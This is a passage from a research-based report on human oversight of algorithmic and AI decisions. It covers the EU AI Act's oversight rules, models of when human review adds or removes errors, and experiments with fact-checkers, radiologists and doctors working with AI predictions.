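- In all other cases, the software selects no default and the screener uses the score alongside the other information.

A report with a score of 10 has no default if the youngest child is five. If the youngest is eight, the default is not to investigate. Supervisors can override both defaults, and the department reports that they do so regularly. The county controls overrides in both directions, while the European Banking Authority limits only those that lower a borrower's estimated risk.

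After the decision to investigate, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score. A false alarm can still lead to an investigation of a family, but it cannot directly influence the investigator's conclusions. The same reasoning supports separate readings of a mammogram.

The department defends the tool partly by pointing out that, before it was introduced, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. If the tool's own scores define these risk groups, as they do in the department's other comparisons, the figures measure how often screeners disagreed with the tool, not how often they were wrong. The department plans to give screeners feedback on which kinds of override improve decisions and which make them worse.

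### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes credit scoring, decisions about essential public benefits and many medical devices. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 14 does not mention the opposite mistake, automation neglect.

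Article 26 separately requires the banks, hospitals and agencies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A benefits officer who needs three signatures to override the system but none to follow it arguably lacks that authority.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. A breast clinic follows a similar rule if it recalls a woman only when both readers agree. Requiring two people to confirm a match reduces false matches but also misses more true ones.

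These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring and public benefits, and a year later for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

### Can people provide the oversight?

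Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, doubts that rules of this kind work. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials be free to override the algorithm, and some required meaningful human involvement. Green argues that all the policies assume people can recognise an algorithm's mistakes, while most of the evidence suggests that they cannot do so reliably, and that they follow bad advice and reject good advice. He also thinks the policies do harm, because an agency can use a faulty tool, claim that an official is supervising it and then blame that official when it fails.

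Some arithmetic shows why oversight is harder than it sounds. Suppose a model makes yes-or-no decisions, and let e be the share it gets wrong. An official corrects a share c of its mistakes, but also reverses a share f of its correct decisions. She reduces the total number of mistakes only if

c × e > f × (1 − e).

If a model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, an official who reviews its decisions reduces the total number of mistakes only if the share of wrong decisions she corrects is more than nine times the share of correct decisions she reverses. If she corrects 30% of the wrong decisions and reverses 5% of the correct ones, she fixes 30 mistakes and adds 45, so the total rises from 100 to 115. If the model is wrong only 2% of the time, the first share must be more than 49 times the second. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. Her review could still be worthwhile if the 30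 mistakes she fixes are much more serious than the 45 she adds.

Green proposes that, before adopting a tool, an agency should have to explain why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only with democratic approval. To test the oversight, an agency could give officials past cases with known outcomes, including some where the model was wrong, and measure both c and f.

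This standard would have prevented many agencies from relying on a signature alone. But officials who work without a model rarely have to prove that they decide well. Given Meehl's results, an agency that waits for proof may keep a method that makes more mistakes than the one under review. Some of the evidence about oversight is also encouraging. When a fault corrupted some Allegheny scores, screeners' decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the wrong ones on their screens.

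There is also a case for keeping a responsible person, even one who catches few errors. The baker needs someone who can listen to her explanation about the roadworks and change the decision. A harmed patient or defendant needs someone who must answer for the harm. An institution needs someone who will notice when complaints accumulate and can switch the tool off.

These reasons do not require the responsible person to review each case. The head of an agency could answer for the choice of a tool, while a caseworker answers only for what she could reasonably have known. Without this division, the caseworker may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failure of an automated system she had little control over.

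American doctors and hospitals are now arguing about this division with the makers of medical AI. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing care providers want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the devices' safety and performance, because they say developers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups have an obvious interest in that answer. It makes sense for errors that show up only across thousands of patients, but less sense when the doctor knows that last week's operation is missing from the patient's record.

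## When theory says a combination beats both

Economists and computer scientists have tried to predict when a person who reviews a model's decisions will correct more mistakes than she adds. In their theories, this depends mainly on how much information the person has that the model lacks, and on how well she combines it with the model's output.

### Why extra information cannot hurt an ideal reasoner

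A doctor who always makes the best possible use of what she knows cannot make worse decisions on average after seeing a model's prediction, because she can ignore it. She also cannot do worse than the model alone, because she can set aside her own information and follow the prediction. Synergy is therefore never negative for her, and it is positive if each source would sometimes improve a decision based on the other.

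The gain from combining can be large. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and a model draw on different evidence, and each raises the alarm for 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. One alarm raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two raise it to 83%. If treatment is worthwhile only above 50%, an alarm from the doctor or the model alone would not justify it. Alarms from both would, and they would find 49% of the sick (70% of 70%).

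### How people count shared evidence twice

That calculation works because the doctor and the model make their mistakes independently, but a radiologist and a model that study the same image often do not.

Suppose that one in ten patients with a certain kind of scan has a tumour, so the odds are 1 to 9. The model's result is six times as likely with a tumour as without one, and the radiologist's own impression is four times as likely. Both judgements rest on the same shadow in the image, so once she knows the model's result, her impression adds much less, say a factor of 1.5. Multiplying the odds by 6 and by 1.5 gives 9 to 9, or 50%. If she treated the two judgements as independent, she would multiply by 6 and by 4 and get 24 to 9, or 73%, which is too high.

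Suppose also that a needless operation does one and a half times as much harm as a missed tumour, so surgeons should operate only when the probability of a tumour is above 60%. Double counting then leads them to operate when they should not. Of 100 such patients, 50 have a tumour, so operating on nobody would miss 50 tumours. Operating on everyone would mean 50 needless operations, which do as much harm as 75 missed tumours. The radiologist alone would have put the probability at 31% and the model alone at 40%, so either would have led to the right decision.

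Psychologists call this mistake correlation neglect, and the next section describes an experiment that measured it in radiologists. To work out when it matters, Amin and colleagues split the effect of a model's advice into the gain an ideal reasoner would get from it and the loss from combining it badly. If the loss is larger, the expert does worse with the model than without it.

They then suppose that the expert and the model each draw some clues from a common pool. The overlap is the share of the model's clues that the expert already has. The expert knows how reliable the model is but treats all its clues as new. If her own clues are worth as much as the general knowledge everyone starts with, the formulas give the ranges below. The figures compare the number of clues the model uses with the number the expert uses.

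| Overlap | Expert does best alone | Expert with model does best | Model does best alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Never | Up to 2 times as many | More than 2 times |
| Two thirds | Fewer than 0.67 times | 0.67 to 1.11 times | More than 1.11 times |
| 85% | Fewer than 1 times | Never | More than 1 times |

When the expert's and the model's information overlaps by two thirds, a weak model mostly duplicates what the expert knows and makes her too sure of it. A strong model does better without her, because she distorts its answer by counting her own clues again. The combination beats both only when the model's strength falls in a narrow range between these two cases.

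An expert's information can overlap heavily with a model's even if she also has private information. A loan officer may know about the roadworks outside the bakery but otherwise rely on the same accounts as the model. Her bank could reduce the double counting of those accounts by asking her only for facts that are missing from the file. Amin and colleagues suggest changing the model instead, by training it to predict what experts miss.

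They leave measuring overlap in real tasks to later research, so nobody can yet look up which row of the table applies to a given hospital. They also conclude that a good enough model will always do better alone, but this depends on their assumption that people never learn to discount evidence they share with the model. If the person were an ideal reasoner and still knew something the model did not, the combination would stay ahead however good the model became.

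### Dividing cases by measured accuracy

An institution can divide work between its staff and a model without knowing why the staff combine information badly, but it needs to know how often they are right. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) turns this idea into a method.

In this analysis, a calibrated model gives each case a probability x that the answer is yes. V(x) is the chance that a person who sees x decides correctly. If the model decided alone, it would pick the more likely answer and be right with probability max{x, 1 − x}, the larger of x and 1 − x. The institution should automate the cases where max{x, 1 − x} exceeds V(x) and leave the others to people.

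Suppose a model gives 100 cases a prediction of 0.9 and another 100 a prediction of 0.55, and that people who see these predictions get 82 cases right in the first group and 66 in the second (V(0.9) = 0.82 and V(0.55) = 0.66). People would then get 148 of the 200 cases right. The model alone would get 90 and 55 right, for a total of 145. If the model decides the first group and people decide the second, they get 156 right.

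An ideal reasoner could always follow the prediction, so her V(x) would never fall below max{x, 1 − x}. Automation therefore helps only where people use the prediction so badly that they do worse than the prediction alone.

The institution can also use this curve to decide how much of the prediction to reveal. Suppose half the cases have a prediction of 0.5 and half 0.9. If the institution shows people the exact figure for each case, their accuracy is the average of V(0.5) and V(0.9). If it tells them only that the average is 0.7, their accuracy is V(0.7). Showing the exact figure is at least as good if V is convex, meaning that the curve never rises above a straight line between two of its points. But if people stop making an effort when a prediction looks confident, the curve may rise above such a line, and the institution may do better by hiding some of the detail.

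All this assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys. Under this assumption, someone who sees "0.7" is right as often as someone who is told that the prediction is either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal chances, and the wording of the message has no effect.

This assumption usually fails when the person and the model share evidence. In the extreme case, she always reaches the same probability as the model on her own. If she hears that the prediction is either 0 or 1, with equal chances, she will know which from her own estimate and will always be right. If she hears that it is exactly 0.5, she will be right half the time. Both messages convey a probability of 0.5, so V(0.5) has no single value. The method is therefore least reliable when evidence is shared, which is also when double counting is most likely.

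### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on fact-checking. They recruited American adults through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and asked them to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. About 65% of the statements were true. Participants saw a calibrated prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access in this experiment, and could search the web themselves. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that grew with their accuracy.

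In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements, and their answers were used to estimate V(x). They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4o alone at 73.3%, but which was more accurate depended on the model's prediction. When the prediction was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the model. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have done better to follow it.

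The researchers used the curve to predict how accurate different arrangements would be, and they tested five of them on 2,000 new participants in September 2024.

| Arrangement | Forecast accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see the prediction | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Model decides confident cases; people decide the rest without the prediction | 74.8% | 74.7% |
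| People decide everything and see one of three levels of prediction | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact prediction | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without the prediction | 67.3% | 68.9% |

(The forecast for people who see every exact prediction is simply the July result.)

The forecasts were off by at most 1.6 percentage points. People without predictions did better than forecast, probably because statements that were easy for the model were also somewhat easy for them. This slightly violates the assumption behind V(x), but it did not change which arrangement performed best.

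The best arrangement was 1.6 points more accurate than GPT-4o alone and 2.6 points more accurate than people who saw every prediction, so it achieved synergy. Nearly all of the gain came from dividing the statements. Showing people the prediction in the cases they decided added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Collecting people's answers and combining them with the predictions by formula would not have helped much either, since the best formula the researchers could find reached 75.3%.

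People gave the predictions too little influence, and the researchers attributed most of this to overconfidence rather than automation neglect. Participants weighed GPT-4o's predictions roughly as they should have but trusted their own research too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimated that correcting the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the neglect of the model would have raised it by 0.1.

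A designer might try to offset this by exaggerating the predictions, for instance by showing 100% whenever the model gives 75% or more. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that this would raise accuracy to 74.7% if people kept reacting as before. Once people learned that the figures were inflated, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the result with unaltered predictions.

### What a better model changes

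With this method, researchers can replace the model without repeating the experiment. Agarwal and colleagues kept the V(x) they had measured in 2024 and substituted predictions from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements. With web access, the model alone was right 86.4% of the time, and the best division of cases would raise that to 86.7%.

People would still decide 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. But people and the model are about equally good on most of these, so who decides them hardly affects accuracy. If people decided every statement after seeing the model's predictions, accuracy would be 83.0%, more than three percentage points below the model alone.

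This calculation describes people as they were in 2024, and nobody has tested it on new participants. The researchers also checked 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol's answer differed from the answer key, and found the key wrong or ambiguous on 12 of them. The model's true accuracy may therefore be higher than measured, which would leave even less for people to add.

The result may not carry over to professionals. Participants in the experiment had no special training and mostly used Google and Wikipedia, which a model with web access can also search. A child protection screener may know something about a family that no database contains, so her V(x) could exceed max{x, 1 − x} even when the model is confident. Professionals may also have different biases. In the earlier experiment with radiologists, participants judged their own skill about right but gave the model too little weight. Among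 the fact-checkers, people's assessments and GPT-4o's were only weakly correlated (0.13 to 0.20, depending on whether the statement was true), so the assumption behind V(x) nearly held. It would probably hold less well for radiologists who study the same image as the model.

A bank would also struggle to estimate V(x), because it sees repayment outcomes only for the loans it approved (the selective labels problem), whereas the researchers had an answer for every statement. The method can handle goals other than accuracy, such as treating some mistakes as worse than others, but each goal requires measuring a new curve.

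### Training a model to leave cases to the expert

Computer scientists approach delegation by building it into the model's training. In learning to defer, a program learns both to predict and to recognise which cases it should hand to an expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, split the task between a classifier, which gives an answer, and a rejector, which decides whether to use that answer or ask the expert. In the simplest version, training tries to minimise

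(classifier's mistakes on the cases it keeps) + (expert's mistakes on the cases she receives).

The best possible rule gives a case to the expert whenever she is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. The program must estimate that likelihood for her without access to her private information, so it learns from past cases with records of her decisions and the correct answers.

A simple classifier that shares cases with an expert may do better if it is trained only on the cases it will decide. Training it on all cases and then comparing its confidence with the expert's record would work with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, but fitting a simpler model to cases the expert handles well can make it less accurate on the rest. Suppose half of a bank's applicants are shops and half are farms, and the officer is right about 95% of shops and 60% of farms. A simple model trained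 on both is right about 75% of each, because no single formula suits both. If the bank sends the shops to the officer and the farms to this model, it gets 85% of all applicants right. A model trained only on farms would be useless for shops, but it might be right about 90% of farms, which would raise the total to 92.5%.

Mozannar and Sontag wanted the program to find such divisions. Minimising the sum of mistakes directly is too hard for a computer, so they treated "ask the expert" as one more possible answer and designed a smoother measure of error. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this measure leads to the best rule. They tested the approach on photographs, offensive language and chest X-rays, but the X-ray experts were simulated. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites later work that extends learning to defer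 to several experts and to limits on their workload.

The basic method treats the expert's accuracy on each case as fixed. In practice, she may decide differently once she knows which cases the model has removed. Agarwal and colleagues worked out an example in which GPT-4o approves the statements most likely to be true and people judge the rest without a prediction. If people behave as before, they are forecast to judge 61.2% of the remaining statements correctly. If they know that many of the true statements have been removed, they should become more suspicious, and the forecast rises to 65.3%. A radiologist who receives only the scans that a model could not clear is in a similar position, and her hospital should tell her that the scans have been filtered.

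### Spending human effort where it adds most

Delegation usually means handing over a whole case, but an institution could save more by asking the expert about only part of it. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied this for scientific peer review in *When Should Humans Step In?*. A language model can cheaply rate a paper on many points, but it tends to be too generous.

One study divided a paper review into ten aspects and had a language model rate all of them. A selection rule then picked a few aspects where a human reviewer's rating replaced the model's, and a statistical model predicted the final score from the combined ratings. On about 3,400 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, this method predicted the score about as well with 20% to 30% of the human information as with all of it. Fixed selection rules from a simple linear model did about as well as more elaborate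 ones.

In the linear version, the value of asking a person about one aspect depends on how much that aspect affects the final result and how uncertain the person's answer is once the AI's rating is known. For a business loan, the AI may assess the accounts almost as well as the loan officer, so her view of them adds little even though the accounts matter a lot. If the AI's estimate of the owner's competence is poor, and competence affects repayment, the bank should have her spend her time visiting the owner.

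Tan and colleagues treated the human ratings as correct and tried to predict the reviewers' final score. They therefore showed how to reproduce human judgement at lower cost, which is less useful if the reviewers are wrong. A lender using the same method would need to predict repayment instead, and would again face the problem of selective labels.

### Effort and blame

Delegation rules based on past accuracy also assume that people will keep trying as hard as they did, but a good model gives them less reason to. Agarwal and colleagues cite theoretical work by the economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans (2020), who found that an organisation may do better by revealing only part of an accurate prediction, because the full prediction discourages people from gathering their own information.

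Suppose a doctor catches 60% of a model's mistakes when she checks its results, but thinks checking is worth her time only if it prevents at least five mistakes per 100 cases. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, checking prevents six mistakes per 100 cases, so she checks and four remain. The hospital then buys a model that is wrong 5% of the time. Checking would now prevent only three, so she stops and five remain. The hospital ends up with more mistakes from a more accurate model, even though the doctor is unbiased and uses her time sensibly by her own standard, which differs from the hospital's.

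In the fact-checking experiment, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o was certain it was true than when it gave a 50% probability. Across all statements, showing predictions reduced the measures of effort by about a tenth and reduced accuracy only slightly. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a field experiment with recruiters by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which the effect on effort was larger. A more precise AI reduced effort by almost 40%, and less precise advice led to better decisions.

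A recommendation may also change what a mistake costs the person who makes it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, describe a judge who must release or detain a defendant. Let a be the harm of detaining someone who would have caused no trouble, and b the harm of releasing someone who commits a crime or misses court. To minimise harm, she should release him if the probability of trouble is no more than

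a / (a + b).

If the algorithm recommends detention and she releases him anyway, she will take extra blame, d, if he then causes trouble. For her own sake she will release him only if the probability is no more than

a / (a + b + d).

With a = 1 and b = 4, the limit is 20%. If the extra blame is 6, the limit falls to about 9%. Suppose the judge learns that a man missed his last hearing because he was in hospital, and she puts his risk at 15% after considering the recommendation. She should release him, but she detains him, and the court gains nothing from her private information. The reverse happens if she fears blame for detaining someone the algorithm would have released.

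The judge's decision would look like automation bias in the court's records, even though she estimated the risk correctly. Training her to interpret risk scores would not help, but changing how the court treats judges whose overrides turn out badly might. A study of bail judges in Kentucky, described in a later section, found that recommendations change how judges weigh risks.

McLaughlin and Spiess propose that an algorithm should recommend the cautious option less often if people are afraid to depart from its recommendations, and should give no recommendation when it is unsure. With no recommendation to depart from, the judge faces no extra blame in the cases where their own information matters most. Allegheny County similarly sets no default for scores in the middle range, though screeners still see them.

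This advice appears to conflict with the fact-checking result, where showing the exact prediction in uncertain cases did no harm. But nobody blamed the fact-checkers for disagreeing with GPT-4o, and they could lose only a small bonus. The curve V(x) depends on such conditions. If a hospital measures V(x) in a trial without consequences and then holds doctors liable for overriding the model, the doctors may decide differently than they did in the trial.

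## Controlled experiments with professionals

Experiments can show more clearly than a bank's or hospital's records whether experts, on balance, improve a model's decisions. Researchers choose cases with known answers, randomly assign which experts see the model's output, and score the model alone on the same cases. They can then calculate both augmentation and synergy.

### Results across many experiments

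Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The participants ranged from doctors to students and crowdworkers, so the averages do not describe professionals in particular.

Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality. To put them on one scale, the researchers used a statistic called Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores (the standard deviation). Suppose doctors without AI average 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds of them score between 60 and 80. If doctors with AI average 75 points, g is +0.5.

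Augmentation averaged +0.64, or about six points on that test. Synergy averaged −0.23, so the pair would score about two points lower than the better of the two working alone. The size and sign of the synergy depended on the task and on which of the two was better at it.

| Experiments | Average synergy (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People better alone | +0.46 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
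| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (could be chance) |

When the AI was better alone, people improved a lot with its help (an augmentation of +0.74) but still did worse than the AI. When people were better alone, synergy was clearly positive, meaning that people and AI together did better than either alone. This fits the researchers' suspicion that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. However, the comparison is between different experiments, and those where people were better may have differed in other ways too.

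In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the meta-analysis mostly tests that arrangement. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average synergy was +0.22, but the plausible range, from −0.42 to +0.87, is too wide to tell whether the effect is positive or negative.

Comparing the combination with "the better of the two" also puts it at a slight disadvantage. If a person and a model are equally good, one will usually score higher by luck, and the combination is then compared with that lucky score. A hospital choosing between them in advance would sometimes choose wrong. This is unlikely to explain a loss as large as −0.54, but it could explain some of the smaller ones.

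The 2024 results mostly concern older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covered only generative AI and drew on almost none of the same studies. Augmentation averaged +0.53 over 1,955 results from 420 papers. Only 171 of those results came from experiments that also measured the AI alone, and for these synergy averaged −0.35, so the loss persisted with more capable AI.

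AI agents did nearly all the work for the new synthesis, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had an agent based on a different family of models check another sample. They say these checks were too small to be a formal test of reliability, so the precise figures may not be fully reliable.

In the newer experiments, augmentation and synergy were both higher when people and AI handled separate parts of the work. Augmentation was also higher when the AI explained its answers, and crowdworkers gained less than other participants. None of these factors made a significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. The researchers treat the new associations as hypotheses to test, because experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in their tasks, participants or AI.

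### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

Pooled results show that human-AI pairs often do worse than the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues designed their radiology experiment to find out what goes wrong when an expert reads an AI's prediction. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and had them assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals.

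The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. This two-by-two design separates the effect of the AI's predictions from the effect of the clinical history, which the AI lacks.

Radiologists differ greatly in skill, so the researchers compared each radiologist's performance across conditions. In the largest version of the experiment, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients' X-rays, 15 under each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients' X-rays under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. The remaining 35 read 50 patients' X-rays first without the AI and then with it.

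For each X-ray, the radiologist estimated the probability of several findings and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: a cloudy area in the lungs and an abnormality of the heart or the centre of the chest.

Most such findings have no definitive test, and doctors order the tests that do exist mainly for patients who already look ill. The researchers therefore asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai hospital in New York to assess all 324 patients using each patient's X-ray and history. They counted a finding as present if the five radiologists gave it an average probability above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that standard, so if the AI noticed something that all five experts had missed, the researchers would have counted it as an error. The main results stayed the same when they built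 the standard in other ways, for example by leaving out cases where the experts were unsure.

The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. One measure of accuracy is how often a patient with a finding gets a higher probability than a patient without it. Guessing would score 50%. CheXpert scored 85%, better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined each radiologist's unaided estimate with the AI's scored 88%, so the radiologists had useful information to add.

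On average, seeing the AI's predictions did not bring the professionals' estimates closer to the diagnostic standard, although it narrowed the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%. They also took about 4% longer with the AI. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average distance from the standard by 4.0%.

The average effect was nearly zero because gains and losses offset each other. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI predicted with confidence that a finding was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was in the middle of the range. The AI also improved accuracy among radiologists who had been unsure and reduced it among those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. An ideal reasoner would not have lost accuracy in any of these groups.

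To describe the mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source. In terms of odds, their equation is

odds after seeing the AI = (factor from the AI)^b × (own odds)^d.

The factor from the AI is how many times more likely its prediction is when the finding is present than when it is absent. An ideal reasoner has b = 1 and d = 1, and counts only what the AI adds to her own evidence. The radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, which is severe automation neglect. An AI result that should have multiplied the odds by 6 multiplied them by only about 1.6.

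Automation neglect alone would have made the AI less helpful but not harmful, because radiologists would still have adjusted their assessments in the right direction, though by too little. The harm came from correlation neglect, the double counting of evidence described in the previous section. The researchers compared several versions of their equation, and the one that fitted best assumed that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen in the same image.

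Double counting can even push an estimate the wrong way. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 60%, and then the AI gives 30%. This should make her less sure, because a shadow as clear as the one she saw would normally have led the AI to a higher figure. With the measured weights, she would instead go up to about 67%, because 30% is above the usual 10% and so is treated as further evidence for the finding.

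The researchers sorted the radiologists' unaided assessments by what the AI's prediction really added to them, and this explains the missing gain:

- In 25% of assessments, the prediction contained at least as much new evidence as it appeared to. With the AI, radiologists ended up 9.5 percentage points closer to the standard.
- In 52%, it pointed in the right direction but contained less new evidence than it appeared to. They ended up 3.2 points further away.
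- In the remaining 22.5%, it pointed in the wrong direction for someone who ignored the overlap. They ended up 4.2 points further away.

Weighted by their frequency, the changes almost cancel out.

General distrust of the AI does not obviously explain why the radiologists neglected it. Before they began, they learned how well the AI had performed against doctors and saw 50 examples of its output. In a survey at the end, only 16% called it inaccurate. They also lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, which they might have been unwilling to do if they feared liability for a missed finding. The weights varied among the radiologists, and 48% of them improved with the AI.

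Agarwal and colleagues then calculated how best to use the AI's prediction to decide who should read each X-ray. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. If radiologists reasoned ideally, the best rule would send far more cases to radiologists who see the prediction. The researchers conclude that people and AI should mostly handle cases separately, unless training can correct radiologists' reasoning mistakes.

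That conclusion applies to these radiologists and a 2019 model. A stronger model would be more accurate on the cases it decides alone, and radiologists might give it more weight. They could still double count evidence, because the model would use the same image they do. Like other delegation rules, this one assumes that radiologists would read the remaining cases as they did before.

### Doctors with a language model

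CheXpert gave the radiologists a few probabilities. A language model can discuss a case, suggest diagnoses and give reasons, which might make it easier for a doctor to see what it adds. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 50 American doctors in late 2023. All of them could use their usual reference works and search engines, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

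Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. They listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Other doctors graded the answers without knowing which doctors had used GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92% with a prompt the researchers had refined.

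The difference between the two groups of doctors could plausibly have been anything from −4 to +8 points. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that this range rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The model's score when working alone came from only three runs through the cases, and its lead over the unaided doctors could have been anywhere from 2 to 30 points. The trial did not test why the doctors gained so little. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

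Another early trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, found a clearer benefit on a different kind of question. In it, 92 doctors worked through five cases about what to do for a patient, such as which tests to order and how to weigh the risks of a treatment. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. The extra time may partly explain the better score.

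#### Changing the order of judgement

Researchers from the diagnosis trial then tried to design a better way of working with the model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether the doctor or the AI should go first. They set up a version of GPT-4 to give its own assessment, compare it with the doctor's, and list where the two agreed and disagreed. Seventy American doctors worked on written cases in the same format. One group saw the AI's opinion before answering, while the other answered first and could revise their answers after seeing it.

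Doctors who saw the AI first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI, so both orders produced augmentation. They did not produce synergy, because the model alone scored 87% in the detailed results (90% in the abstract), though its lead over the doctors who used it could also be due to chance.

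The 75% is an imperfect baseline because it comes from the first answers of doctors who knew they could revise them. These doctors may have tried less hard than doctors with only one attempt, and some would have improved their answers on a second look even without the AI. A group that reconsidered its answers without the AI would have shown how much of the 7-point gain came from the second look.

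On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer most likely to affect a patient, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered before seeing it. But an institution that chose this order would have no record of what doctors thought beforehand, so it could not count how often the AI corrected or misled them. In the group that answered first, the score on these parts rose in 52 cases after the doctor saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12.

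However, asking the doctor to go first did not guarantee two independent opinions, because the doctors pasted their answers into the system along with the case. Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to analyse the case before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that the answers influenced its analysis anyway. A hospital could keep the opinions separate, as it can with two readers of a mammogram, by running the model on the case before giving it the doctor's answers.

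#### Training doctors

Training might also help doctors use the model better, and a trial in Pakistan reported a much larger effect among trained doctors. According to LUMS, the university in Lahore whose researchers took part, 58 doctors first received 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to recognise its mistakes. Those who then used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, scored 71% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those using ordinary online resources.

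Both groups had the training, so the 28-point difference reflects the effect of access to the model on trained doctors. To measure the effect of the training, the researchers would have needed an untrained group with GPT-4o. Comparing this result with the 2-point difference in the American trial does not isolate the effect of training either, because the Pakistani doctors used a newer model and had far more room to improve. They scored 43% without the model, while the Americans scored 74%.

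Training may not protect doctors from bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes another trial in Pakistan, from the summer of 2025. The doctors had completed a 20-hour course and could choose whether to consult the model. One group received advice without errors, and the other received some wrong recommendations. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, reports that the first group scored 84.9% and the second about 14 points lower.

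Both groups had AI advice, so the 14 points measure how much worse doctors did with faulty advice than with sound advice. The newsletter wrongly presents this as the harm done by using AI. A hospital would also want to know how the doctors would have scored with no advice, and how often the model makes such mistakes in ordinary use. If such mistakes are rare, doctors could gain more from the model's correct answers than they lose from its wrong ones.

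*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that the format of GPT-4's explanations also affected doctors' accuracy when they used its advice to diagnose patients from images. The cases came from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, so GPT-4's training data may have included some of them. The researchers thought memorisation unlikely to explain its performance because it made frequent mistakes. The cases in the American diagnosis trials, by contrast, had never been public.

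### Test cases and real decisions

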